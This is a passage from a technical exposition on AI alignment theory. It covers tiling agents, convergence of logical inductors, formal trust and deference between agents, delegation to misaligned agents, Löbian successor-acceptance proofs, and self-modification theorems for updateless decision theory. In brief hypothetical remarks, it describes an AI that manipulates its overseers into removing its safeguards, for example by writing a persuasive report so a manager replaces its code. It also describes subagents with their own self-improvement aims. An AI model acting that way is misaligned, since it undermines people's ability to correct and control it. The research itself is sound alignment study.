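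Later successors have longer to think and may make smaller mistakes, but an agent that relies on adding up bounds in this way can trust an endless chain only if the errors shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Convergence to zero is not sufficient, even at a known rate. Suppose there is one handover a day and the loss from the handover on day s is at most 1/s. From day 10,000, the bound on the total loss over the next 100 million handovers is about 9.2. That is far below the 10,000 it would be if the bound on each loss stayed at 1/10,000, but it is still too large to be useful. If the loss on day s is instead at most 1/s², the bound for an endless chain starting on day 10,000 is about 0.0001.

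### More equations every day

The problem is worse for a logical inductor, because no single bound like 1/t covers all the steps. The restricted tiling theorem for c steps requires that, after every possible sequence of c recent actions, the agent values its own choice about as highly as the best available action. With two actions, that means 2^c approximate equalities, which is 1,024 for c = 10 and over a million for c = 20.

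For c = 10, all 1,024 errors eventually stay below 0.001, but how long this takes depends on the slowest error to converge, and the theorem gives no bound on that time.

If c grows with time, such a day may never come. Considering a single rival rule reduces the number of equalities, because only the pasts that this rule would produce matter, but it doesn't give them a common rate. Suppose one new equality becomes relevant each day, and the k-th becomes accurate only on day 2^k. On day 1,000, nine of the 1,000 equalities are accurate, and on day one million, 19 of the million are. Each equality eventually becomes accurate, but the accurate share tends to zero. An argument that needs all of them at once would require *uniform convergence*, meaning a single rate that covers them all.

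The write-up of the theorem illustrates this with a parable. A swimmer on the shore wants to reach a distant island that keeps receding. She is convinced that anyone who kept swimming would get there, but she stays on land because she isn't quite sure that at each stroke she would choose to keep swimming rather than, for some unknown reason, to drown.

The tiling proof is an induction that extends the agent's trust in itself one step at a time. The swimmer would trust herself for one stroke, but she has trouble extending that trust from k strokes to k + 1. Each extension relies on her later self choosing the best action, which she expects only approximately. With a doubt of 1 in 1,000 per stroke, she has about a 90% chance of completing 100 strokes, but less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of completing 10,000. She can become surer of each stroke as time passes, but the island is moving away, so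 she also needs more strokes.

### Is a result about the limit worth having?

These results are most useful as a test of designs. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski considers the tiling requirement fruitful because it rules out so much, including most existing decision theories. An agent that explores, for example, would prefer a successor that doesn't, no matter how long the agent has been learning. More computing time won't fix a failure like this, which persists in the limit. Passing the test is less informative, since a design can be consistent in the limit and still make a fatal change on day 1,000.

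Garrabrant and colleagues see a different use for such a guarantee, which is to guide design. They expect practical systems to rely on approximations, and think these will be easier to make robust if scientists can relate them to an idealised algorithm that is known to behave well. They compare this to a method for training neural networks that its inventors could relate to Bayesian inference. The hope is sensible, but they also describe logical inductors as having "uncomputable convergence bounds", so an approximation can't get a convergence rate from the algorithm it approximates.

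Demski is sceptical of convergence arguments about real learning systems. In the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, a commenter suggested working out what a system with poorly understood internals would converge to, and checking whether that had desirable properties. Demski answered that "convergence time will be too long for interesting learning systems", and that such a system might contain agents with their own opinions about how it should improve itself. His objection is particularly strong for self-modification, because a theorem about the limit describes a program that keeps running, and a program that replaces itself early may never reach that limit.

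The two positions are compatible. Demski uses tiling to choose between decision theories, and he objects to using a limit as evidence that a particular system is safe. He also thinks that tiling results are still far from offering concrete, non-obvious advice.

### Estimates that are as good as any fast rival's

Another approach is to ask for the best estimate an agent can make within a time limit. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with an example. A car passes with the number 7614829 on its plate, and a friend offers you 10 to 1 that the number is not prime. You can't test this in your head, but you can see that the number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. From that and how common primes of that size are, you can estimate that its chance of being prime is a little over 20%. You should therefore take the bet, even though you would lose it, because the number is 271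 × 28,099.

Kosoy considers a family of questions and a probability distribution over them for each size k. An estimator is a program that answers every question with a number, in time polynomial in k. It is *optimal* if, for every rival program that also runs in polynomial time,

average squared error of the estimator ≤ average squared error of the rival + ε(k),

where ε(k) is an amount that quickly shrinks towards zero as k grows. In one version, ε is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on.

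This improves on logical induction in some respects. Every estimate arrives within a time limit, while the known algorithm for logical induction needs a huge amount of computation each day. Kosoy also shows how to build an estimator when a fast program can generate practice questions with roughly correct answers. The estimator tries every program up to a certain length on these questions and uses the one with the smallest error. The warehouse program could do something similar with simulated order books.

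But ε(k) may be different for each rival, and the definition doesn't set its value at any particular k. An estimator could give absurd answers for every size up to a million and still be optimal, for much the same reason that a market's prices can be bad for its first million days. The guarantee also covers only the average over questions. In the number plate example, the estimate was reasonable even though the bet lost. An agent making one permanent change is also placing a single bet, and a guarantee about the average doesn't cover the result of that bet.

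One of Kosoy's results bears on how an agent could estimate the outcomes of actions it won't take. If it is hard enough to tell that a condition is false, optimal estimators agree closely on the probability of an outcome given that condition, even when the condition is false. An agent that couldn't easily predict its own choice might therefore have meaningful estimates for the actions it rejects. However, the result requires that the estimated probability of the condition not be too small, so it doesn't cover an action that the agent is nearly certain to reject. The definition of an optimal estimator also concerns only the accuracy of estimates, so a tiling theorem would still need an argument about how a successor uses them.

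### Regret and traps

Learning theory often measures decisions by *regret*, the amount by which a learner's total reward falls short of what the best policy for its environment would have earned. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average regret per step tends to zero. Researchers have proved such bounds for simple problems such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts.

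In a comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that any reasonable learning algorithm must have vanishing regret in the limit, when averaged over environments with some natural set of weights. Kosoy believes this is true of current deep reinforcement learning too, but adds that nobody yet knows how to describe the right weights or the rate of convergence.

Permanent mistakes are a problem for the whole approach. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which continues Kosoy's work, defines a *trap* as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least in proportion to time. If traps are possible, no learner can guarantee slower regret growth without further assumptions, even with only finitely many possible environments.

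The warehouse example shows why. Suppose the old planner earns 0.5 a day. In one possible world, the new planner earns 1 a day, and in another it earns 0 and never gives back control. The program can find out which world it is in only by installing the new planner, which is irreversible, so no amount of learning beforehand helps. It loses 0.5 a day from then on if it installs the new planner in the bad world, and 0.5 a day if it never does so in the good one. Tossing a coin to decide gives an expected loss of about 0.25 a day in either world.

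The usual ways to handle traps are to assume there are none or to let the learner restart after each episode, but a program about to replace itself can't rely on either. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* instead lets the learner ask an advisor for help. The paper derives a regret bound for a finite number of possible environments, each with finitely many states.

Such a bound can support a conclusion about a single irreversible step, which a bound on average error usually can't. A trap keeps reducing the learner's reward, so the loss doesn't average out over time. In an invented example, expected regret is at most 200 over 10,000 days, and a trap reduces reward by 0.5 a day. Falling into it during the first 5,000 days would lose the learner at least 2,500, so the chance of this is at most 200/2,500, or 8%.

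For tiling, though, the setting leaves out most of the difficulty. An agent that considers successors as capable as itself can't easily describe its situation as one of a short list of finite environments. The setting also requires an advisor, and the warehouse program can avoid the trap only if that advisor can already tell whether the new planner is safe to install.

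## What does it mean to trust an agent without proving it safe?

An advisor who already knows which changes are safe would solve the warehouse program's problem. Without one, the program can still compare the new planner with the alternatives. *Understanding Trust* defines trust by a comparison of this kind.

### Trust as a preference

Demski and colleagues divide an agent into *agent-moments*, each of which makes a single decision. The *trustor* is an agent-moment that can modify another, the *trustee*. The trustor trusts the trustee if it does not prefer to make any of a stated set of modifications to it. Tiling is trust between an agent's earlier and later moments when the available modifications include some that would remove the properties in question.

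A proof of safety shows that a successor meets a fixed standard, such as never sending a van to the wrong city, whereas trust depends on the alternatives to that successor. If the warehouse program can modify its planner only by switching it off, it may trust a planner that loses one order in ten, because having no planner would be worse. If it could also install a patch that fixes the fault, it would no longer trust the same planner.

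The trustor and trustee need not be the same agent. When a human is the trustor and an AI is the trustee, trust depends on whether people have reason to wish they had built the system differently. When the AI is the trustor, trust depends on whether the AI is content to let people make their own decisions, including a decision to change it or shut it down.

Demski left the proof-based route partly because of how agents work. In the 2024 discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, he writes that maximising expected value describes an agent better than searching for proofs does, and that the probabilistic solutions look much less suspicious. He still wants designers to prove that a system's safety properties tile under assumptions that are as reasonable as possible, and then to check what happens if those assumptions are slightly false. He later said that a safety technique is only as good as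 the argument for it, and that although nobody can prove absolute safety without assumptions, researchers have to keep track of the ones they make.

He also expects reasoning like Löb's to remain useful for cooperation between agents, though he hopes to replace Löb's theorem there with Payor's Lemma. The lemma states that if T proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T proves φ, and its proof doesn't require a self-referential sentence.

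### Deferring to an expert

Philosophers have a well-developed theory of when to rely on someone else's opinions. Write π for your own probabilities and P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. The *reflection principle*, which Bas van Fraassen put forward in 1984, tells you to adopt the expert's probabilities once you learn what they are:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q).

Suppose the warehouse program thinks there is a 50% chance that the ring road is open. It can consult a forecaster that gives "open" a probability of 0.9 if the road is open and 0.2 if it is closed. If the program learns that the forecaster's probability is 0.9, it can be certain that the road is open, but reflection would require it to assign a probability of only 0.9.

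The forecaster did not draw this conclusion itself because it doesn't know its own probability. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls such an expert *modest*. Reflection fails for modest experts in general, because when you suppose that an expert holds particular opinions, you are certain that it holds them, while a modest expert is unsure what its own opinions are. A logical inductor is also modest, since it knows its own prices only approximately.

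One popular repair, *New Reflection*, is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning what its own opinions are. This handles the first forecaster correctly, but it is too permissive. Suppose a second forecaster gives "open" a probability of 0.2 when the road is open and 0.8 when it is closed. If it learned that its probability was 0.2, it would conclude that the road was open, so New Reflection allows the program to defer to it. But anyone who let this forecaster place an even bet on the road would lose every time.

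### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone's opinions means preferring to let them decide. You *value* an expert if, in every decision problem, you expect the expert's choice to be at least as good for you as any option you could pick yourself. The expert chooses using your payoffs and their own probabilities.

They show that this is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call *total trust*. Let X be any quantity that depends on how the world is, and let E(X) be the expert's estimate of it. You totally trust the expert if, for every X and every threshold t:

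E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

So if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate should also be at least t, though it doesn't have to equal the expert's.

The first forecaster passes this test. Suppose the program gains 1 if it uses the ring road when the road is open, loses some amount if it uses the road when the road is closed, and gets 0 if it stays off. The table gives the program's expected payoff if it decides alone, if the forecaster decides, and if a corrected forecaster decides. The corrected forecaster gives "open" a probability of 1 when the road is open and 0 when it is closed.

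| Cost if the road is closed | Program decides | Forecaster decides | Corrected forecaster decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The program never does worse by letting the forecaster decide, but the last column shows that it would still prefer to correct the forecaster if it could. Total trust therefore amounts to trust in Demski's sense only for modifications that replace the expert's choice with an option the trustor picks now.

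Valuing an expert implies total trust. To prove this, suppose total trust fails, so that when the expert's estimate of X is at least t, you expect X to be worth less than t. Now let the expert choose for you between X and a fixed payment just below t. If the payment is close enough to t, the expert takes X exactly when its estimate is at least t, and in those cases you would rather have the payment. You would therefore do better to take the payment every time than to let the expert choose, which means you don't value the expert.

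For the converse, Dorst and colleagues suppose that you prefer some option to the expert's strategy. They then find an option that the expert picks in exactly the cases where the expert estimates its advantage over the strategy to be at least some positive t. In those cases the option and the strategy are the same, so the true advantage is 0. Your estimate for those cases is therefore 0 while the expert's is at least t, which violates total trust.

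The condition has to cover all quantities. Dorst had conjectured that a version restricted to the probabilities of statements would be enough, but the joint paper gives a counterexample. You assign probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 to three possible worlds, in which a bet pays 29, −3 and −13. The expert may hold any of three sets of opinions, and you trust its probabilities in the restricted sense. Whichever set it holds, the expert expects to gain from the bet (6.9, 0.3 or 0.6) and takes it, but you expect to lose 0.26.

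Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) states this result for a single quantity and looks for measures that would cover all quantities at once.

Few experts deserve deference on everything. You may rely on a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain without letting her decide when to throw out your bananas. *Local Trust* describes an expert, Alice, who is overconfident when she reports 75%, but you would still do at least as well by letting her choose whether to take a bet, whatever the payoffs. This is local deference, and it doesn't require you to match her probabilities, even if she knows exactly what they are.

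### How this compares with self-trust

The self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues has almost the same form. The present inductor takes the place of π, its later self is the expert, and the quantity X is 1 if a sentence is true and 0 if it is false. But the theorem covers only efficiently computable sequences of sentences, holds only up to an error that tends to zero, and uses a softened threshold.

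The softening matters because sentences such as φ, "the later price of φ will be below 0.5", make total trust with a sharp threshold impossible. Like the second forecaster, the later price is always on the wrong side of 0.5, though very close to it. It is below 0.5 when φ is true and at least 0.5 when φ is false.

The problem still matters when the later self has to choose. Suppose it must bet a dollar for or against φ at even odds, and it takes the side it considers more likely. If its price for φ is 0.499, φ is true and it bets against φ. If its price is 0.501, φ is false and it bets on φ. It loses a dollar either way, while the present inductor expects to break even on either side. So the present inductor would rather choose the bet now than leave it to the later self, even though the later self has the same goal and almost perfect estimates.

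The remedy is to soften the choice as well. Suppose the later self divides its bet between options whose estimates are nearly equal, and shifts the division smoothly as prices change. *Logical Induction* has no theorem about this, but one seems to follow from Theorem 4.12.3, the weighted rule that lets an inductor replace a quantity with its later estimate:

1. Use the share that the later self puts on each option as the weight for that option. The present value of leaving the choice to the later self is then about equal to the expected value of the later estimates, weighted by those shares.
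2. The later self puts its bet only on options within some small δ of the best, so this is at least the expected later estimate of any single option, minus δ.
3. By Theorem 4.12.1, the expected later estimate of an option is about equal to its present estimate.

So in the limit, the inductor expects to lose at most δ by leaving the choice to its later self. This is close to the result of Dorst and colleagues and, like theirs, assumes that each option has a definite payoff in each possible world, regardless of who chooses it or why. Bets on the state of a road satisfy this assumption, but it may fail for an agent's actions when the environment predicts the agent. Also, if an agent estimates its utility by conditioning on an action it never takes, it gets no feedback to correct a wrong estimate.

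### When the trustee wants something else

The expert in these theorems chooses according to your payoffs, but the warehouse's new planner may define a delivery differently than you do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to an agent that may have its own goals.

Herrmann and colleagues' main theorem concerns an agent that is certain of its own beliefs and goals, and a sufficiently rich set of possible decisions. You would let the agent make all of those decisions only if it shares every strict preference between acts that you would have after learning its beliefs and goals. They conclude that handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment.

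One of their examples shows how a difference in goals can outweigh better information. A box contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability. Alice can open it and receive the contents, or leave it and get 0. If she decides for herself, she always opens it, for an average of 2. She can also let Bob decide, and he first learns one of the values the box does not contain. If he shared her goals, he would earn her an average of 2.33. But Bob's payoff from opening the box is hers plus 4 or minus 3, with equal probability, so he is too willing to open it half the time and too reluctant the other half. Alice's average drops to 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

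Much more misalignment is tolerable for a limited range of decisions. Herrmann and colleagues add a third factor, *reach*, the set of decisions an agent has access to. In another example, Alice has three boxes available and Bob has the same three plus two good ones. With equal chances of facing each box, Alice averages 0.67 alone and 1.9 through Bob, so she would gain even if he charged her a fee of 1. If Bob's worst option were better than Alice's best, she would gain by delegating even if he were trying to minimise her payoff. But reach can also do harm, because a planner that can hire outside drivers or sign contracts has more ways to make a bad decision than one that only sets the order of the day's deliveries.

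Even with shared goals, these theorems describe only what the trustor expects. Suppose the warehouse program believes it is consulting the first forecaster when it is really consulting the second. The program meets every condition for total trust, expects to win every even bet, and loses them all. Experience would correct this mistake quickly if the bets were small and frequent. In simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, a principal that learned by trial and error when to delegate converged on the best policy, but they note that such learning becomes less useful as the stakes rise. A good record is also weaker evidence when the trustee is capable because, as Demski points out, intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, often on purpose.

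### One inductor judging another

In 2026, Demski turned to a model of trust between two different reasoners, which he describes on the website of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. One logical inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and a second represents the progress of AI. He asks when the first should trust the second. He now gives the finer points of decision theory lower priority and considers agents that act on their updated beliefs, because he wants a model somewhat closer to what happens at the leading AI companies.

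He poses this as an open question, and the self-trust theorems do not answer it, because they concern a single market at two different times. If the human market can see the AI market's prices, it can learn from them. Traders that follow those prices will grow rich if the prices are accurate, and their bets will then move the human market. But those traders make their money mainly on questions that somebody later settles. Their success would be little evidence that the AI market's prices are accurate on questions humans cannot check independently, where people would most want to rely on the AI.

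Knowing that the AI market is a logical inductor would not help much either, because that guarantees nothing about its prices on any given day. In the comments on a proof-based result from 2025, its author, Payor, calls this a problem of "grounding" and asks why anyone should think that a probability distribution does something sensible on the particular safety questions they care about.

In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski could imagine researchers solving the whole problem of tiling under logical uncertainty without learning much about when humans can trust AI. His intuition was that such results mainly concern AI systems trusting other AI systems, in cases where the AI's values are already entirely fixed. The two-inductor model addresses part of this concern by making the trustor a separate reasoner, but an inductor has only beliefs, so the model would still need an account of the AI's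 values.

### What proofs can still do

Others have found ways for a proof-based agent to accept a successor as strong as itself. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) reduces the problem to a program X that is asked either whether it wants some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program in every chain of accepted successors that starts from X. X can ask an oracle whether ordinary arithmetic proves a given statement, so the problem ignores all limits on computing.

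A program that accepts only exact copies of itself is a winner, but it would refuse a copy with a single changed comment. One that accepts Y if arithmetic proves that Y is a winner refuses itself, for the reasons behind the Löbian obstacle. A natural compromise is to accept Y if arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". This fails badly:

1. Suppose arithmetic proves that statement. Then X accepts Y.
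2. By definition, a winner accepts only winners. So if X is a winner, Y is too, which is what the statement says.
3. Arithmetic can carry out this argument, so it proves that the statement is true if it has a proof.
4. By Löb's theorem the statement has a proof, and X accepts Y, whatever Y is.

The post solves the problem by counting steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. The circular argument no longer works, because "X accepts Y" implies only that Y is safe for one step fewer than X is.

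X takes the chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If arithmetic proves only true statements, no successor that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two steps. The same argument extends to any number of steps. X accepts itself, many modified versions of itself, and every program that arithmetic can prove to be a winner. Wei Dai suggested another rule, which accepts Y if arithmetic proves that Y always takes the chocolate and accepts no successor that X would refuse.

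Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) takes the same problem and changes what the program has to prove. Call a program "good" if it accepts chocolate and if, for every successor it accepts, there is a proof that the successor is good. Payor's program accepts Y if it finds a proof that Y is good in this sense. To accept itself, it has to prove:

- for every Y, if there is a proof that Y is good, then there is a proof that Y is good.

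This is trivially true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent agent got stuck because it could not go from "there will be a proof of safety" to "it is safe". Payor's program doesn't need that step, because it only requires that a proof will exist. Payor notes that the idea had come up in forum discussion 13 years earlier.

One commenter objected that the definition of "good" refers to itself, so it might have many solutions, and programs built on different solutions would refuse each other. The commenter withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all the solutions are provably equivalent.

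Both rules let an agent approve a successor as strong as itself without predicting its actions, so the agents need not get weaker with each generation. The rules leave the soundness of the proof system for an outside observer to judge. If we trust the system's proofs, we can conclude that every successor will take the chocolate, but the program cannot conclude this itself. Payor considers the result brittle. For example, the program refuses a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, though a program that trusted its own proof system would have no reason to refuse it.

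The rules also deal with a single property that a successor either has or lacks. The warehouse program can't prove that no order will be late, because that depends on traffic. A commenter suggested accepting a successor if its chance of failure is provably below some threshold, with thresholds that shrink fast enough for the whole chain to be almost certainly safe. Payor agreed that realistic settings may call for high probability instead of certainty, but thinks that whatever works with probabilities can also work in logic, once researchers find some missing pieces. Demski bets on the opposite, and so far neither has a result for an agent with realistic limits.

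### Could the top level stay fixed?

Both approaches would matter less if an AI system never had to approve changes to its own foundations. A commenter under *Seeking Collaborators* proposed aiming for systems with a fixed "meta level", where the learning algorithm stays the same but what it learns could become very powerful. The commenter thought that current deep learning already roughly fits this description, and that it might be easier to argue that such a system ends up with desirable properties.

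Demski asked in reply how anyone would become confident that such a system was not improving itself all the way up, since it might contain agents with their own views on self-improvement. The commenter answered that a good guarantee for the whole system would imply that any such agents were too contained to act on those views. That may be true, but the guarantee then has to cover what those agents would do if they could, and the fixed learning algorithm does not provide such a guarantee. The commenter also doubted that people would learn within the next two decades to control what goals a trained system ends up with.

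Preventing an agent from editing its own top level rules out some modifications, but trust still has to cover others. Demski and colleagues count manipulating people among the ways an AI might remove its safeguards. For example, a warehouse program that cannot edit its own planning code could still write a report that persuades the manager to replace that code.

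## When does an updateless agent have no reason to modify itself?

An agent has an obvious reason to modify itself if it can foresee making a later choice that it would object to now. Updateless decision theory (UDT) tries to remove that reason by having the agent always act as it would earlier have wanted to commit to acting. This makes UDT a natural candidate for tiling, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published tiling theorem for it when they wrote *Understanding Trust* (drafted in 2024, published version dated March 2025). They call their own results "mathematical sketches".

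### Paying after the coin has landed

*Counterfactual mugging*, a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, shows why an agent might want to bind itself. A being called Omega, which can predict the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives it $100 if so and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all this.

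Suppose the coin has landed heads. For an agent that updates its beliefs on this fact, paying only loses $10, so it refuses, as both causal and evidential decision theory recommend. But before the toss, the same agent could calculate that a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average, while refusing is worth $0. Given the chance, it would rewrite itself before the toss into an agent that pays, so its way of deciding does not tile.

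A UDT agent pays without rewriting itself. It evaluates "pay on seeing heads" using its *prior*, the beliefs it had before the toss, and uses the sight of heads only to select which of its responses to carry out. Demski and colleagues compare this to maximising total welfare across the agent's possible selves. The self that sees heads gives up $10 so that the self that sees tails can have $100.

Threats work the same way. An agent that updates cannot credibly threaten retaliation that would harm itself, because when the time comes it would rather avoid the harm. A UDT agent follows through if it would have wanted to commit to doing so, so it needs no separate way to bind itself. Secrets are another example. In a card game from *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice holds one of two cards and may show it to Bob. If she shows it whenever that card is better revealed, Bob can infer that she has the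 other card when she doesn't show it. To keep the secret, she has to consider what she would have done with the card she didn't get.

Some philosophers think that UDT and its rivals answer different questions, one about the best policy and the other about the best action. In *coherent care*, Demski cites William MacAskill, who holds that defecting can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. This distinction may settle the dispute about words, but it doesn't help an agent to tile, because an agent that accepts both answers and can rewrite itself before the coin toss will turn itself into one that pays.

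### Choosing one response or the whole policy

Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009. To state his first version, now called UDT 1.0, let an observation o include everything the agent remembers as well as what it currently sees. A policy π gives an action π(o) for every observation. Let π\* be the agent's actual policy and u its utility. UDT 1.0 picks each response separately:

π\*(o) = the action a with the highest E(u | π\*(o) = a).

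The expected value always comes from the prior, whatever the agent has observed.

In February 2010, Dai pointed out that this version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. It remembers these rules throughout.

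Suppose that when the agent considers either press, it assigns probability 0.8 to the other press being red. Red is then worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2, so the agent presses red. It reasons the same way about the other press and ends up with $5, although it could have had $10. With these payouts, it presses red whenever its probability that the other press is red exceeds two thirds.

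An agent can have accurate beliefs about itself and still keep making the worse choice. In *coherent care*, Demski suggests judging a decision theory only on problems where the agent's probabilities match what happens. Suppose one agent always presses red, another always presses green, and each knows this about itself. The first values red at $5 and green at nothing, while the second values green at $10 and red at nothing. Each agent's beliefs are correct for that agent, and UDT 1.0 gives neither a reason to switch.

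The difficulty arises only because the agent can tell the two presses apart. If they looked identical, UDT 1.0 would choose one response for both and press green every time.

Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π\* = the policy π with the highest E(u | π\* = π).

The button problem has four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and UDT 1.1 picks the one that presses green twice. Functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, seems to need the same correction. In the discussion *In the authors' preferred formalization of FDT, agents actually iterate over policies*, a critic accepts that his objection applies to the version that returns a single action, and that returning a policy seems to avoid it.

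### Self-modification as a change of responses

To determine whether either version tiles, Demski and colleagues mark some of the agent's actions as *self-modifying*, meaning that they force the agent to respond in particular ways to particular other observations. For example, the button agent might have a third option at the first press, which is to press green and rewire itself to press green at the second.

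Every self-modifying action m has a counterpart m̂ that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. If m is a robot altering its own circuits with a soldering iron, m̂ is the robot pretending to do this well enough to fool any observer. For the button agent, m̂ is simply pressing green.

The *effective policy* eff(π) describes how an agent with policy π will behave once all its modifications have taken effect. We compute it by replacing a self-modifying action in π with its harmless counterpart, writing the responses that the original action forces directly into the policy, and repeating until no self-modifying actions are left. If the button agent's policy is "press green and rewire, then press red", its effective policy is "press green, then press green".

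The definition works only if this procedure always ends, and ends with the same policy regardless of the order of the steps. The paper therefore excludes endless loops of modifications and cases where two modifications conflict over the same response. It also assumes that every modification succeeds. Because a modification is a fixed list of responses, the model cannot represent one that depends on the current policy, such as "do the opposite of what I would have done".

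### When the agent chooses everything at once

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption.

Under *Policy Fairness*, the value of a policy depends only on its effective behaviour, so if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π\* = π₁) = E(u | π\* = π₂).

Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy (Theorem 1). If a policy π includes a modification, its effective policy eff(π) contains none, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). Since π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility by Policy Fairness. Every self-modifying policy is therefore matched by an equally good policy that modifies nothing. In the button problem, "press green and rewire" and "press green twice" are both worth $10.

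The theorem allows ties between modifying and not modifying, so an agent that breaks ties at random might still modify itself. The change would only commit it to behaviour that was already optimal.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every response, so no part of the agent has to trust another. An agent could repeat the calculation at each decision, but it still wouldn't be reasoning about its other decisions in any significant way. They also consider UDT 1.1 infeasible for a powerful agent. Even an agent with only two possible actions and 50 possible observations would have to compare 2^50 policies, about a million billion. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking when a situation arises, and under the Vingean principle, its earlier self must trust that thinking without doing it in advance.

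### When it chooses one response at a time

UDT 1.0 fits the Vingean principle better than UDT 1.1 does, because it picks each response while unsure what its other responses will be. But it can fall into traps like the button problem, where it has good reason to modify itself into something more like UDT 1.1. A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore has to exclude such traps.

*Policy Coordination* does this directly. It states that if a policy π is at least as good as the agent's actual policy overall, then each of its responses also looks at least as good separately. In symbols, if E(u | π\* = π) is at least as high as the expected utility of the agent's actual policy, then for every observation o:

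E(u | π\*(o) = π(o)) ≥ E(u | π\*(o) = the agent's actual response to o).

The button agent violates this. Pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but pressing green on its own is worth only $2, while pressing red on its own is worth $4.

Theorem 2 states that if both of these assumptions hold, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is by contradiction.

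1. Suppose that at some observation o, the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action m to everything that leaves it unchanged. It follows UDT 1.0, so m is its actual response to o.
2. By Policy Fairness, the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual policy.
3. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's response to o must then look at least as good as m.
4. But the effective policy contains no self-modifying actions, so the agent did not strictly prefer m after all.

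The agent now makes separate decisions, but Demski and colleagues object that its trust in them comes directly from the assumption, which they describe as the agent's "bold and unjustifiable" belief that its own decisions are good. The proof does not depend on how the agent makes those decisions, so the theorem does not explain why an agent should trust them.

### The third theorem

Theorem 3 lets the agent's trust rest on its knowledge of its own decision rule. It concerns an observation o at which the agent could take a self-modifying action m. The following abbreviations help:

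- V(a) is the expected utility if the agent responds to o with a.
- ō is the other observation whose response m would change, and b\_m is the response it would force.
- V(a, b) is the expected utility if the agent responds to o with a and to ō with b.
- W(b) is the expected utility if it responds to ō with b.

Two descriptions of a response to ō also matter. K is whichever b has the highest W(b), so it is the response that UDT 1.0 picks at ō. J is the response to ō in the best pair (a, b), where a is any action that leaves the agent unchanged. An agent may know these descriptions without knowing which responses fit them, just as a chess player can talk about "my best move" before finding it. Quotation marks below show that the agent is using the description. For example, V(a, green) is the value of a if the other press is green, and V(a, "K") is the value of a if the other press is whatever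 UDT 1.0 picks.

The theorem makes five assumptions.

Under *Limited Self-Modification*, a self-modifying action m changes the agent's response to exactly one observation. That observation cannot be the one at which the agent takes m, and m cannot force a further self-modification.

*Fine-Grained Fairness*: forcing a response is worth the same as giving it freely, so V(m) = V(m̂, b\_m).

*Faith in Joint Argmax*: when the agent knows only that its response to ō will come from the best pair, it expects to do at least as well as if it had picked the best pair itself. With a ranging over the actions that leave the agent unchanged:

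maxₐ V(a, "J") ≥ max over a and b of V(a, b).

*Action Coordination* means the agent is certain that choosing the response to ō separately gives the same result as choosing it as part of the best pair, so p("K = J") = 1.

*Knowledge of Decision Procedure* means that the agent is certain it follows UDT 1.0. At ō, the agent therefore assigns p("the response to ō is K") = 1.

The last three assumptions apply to any pair of observations. Demski and colleagues state Faith in Joint Argmax for any restricted set of actions at o, which is more general than the version the proof uses. It follows that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action m, that is, V(m) ≤ maxₐ V(a).

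The proof starts with the value of modifying and ends with the value of the best action that modifies nothing. The value on each line must be at least as large as the one above it. The last column gives the values for the button agent, where m is the action of pressing green and forcing green at the second press.

| Quantity | Compared with the line above | Button agent |
|---|---|---|
| V(m) | | $10 |
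| V(m̂, b\_m) | equal, by Fine-Grained Fairness | $10 |
| maxₐ V(a, b\_m) | at least as large, because m̂ is one of the actions a | $10 |
| max over a and b of V(a, b) | at least as large, because b\_m is one of the responses b | $10 |
| maxₐ V(a, "J") | at least as large, by Faith in Joint Argmax | $10 |
| maxₐ V(a, "K") | should be equal, by Action Coordination | $4 |
| maxₐ V(a) | equal, by Knowledge of Decision Procedure | $4 |

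In the last step, we can drop the condition that the agent's response to ō will be K, because the agent already knows this.

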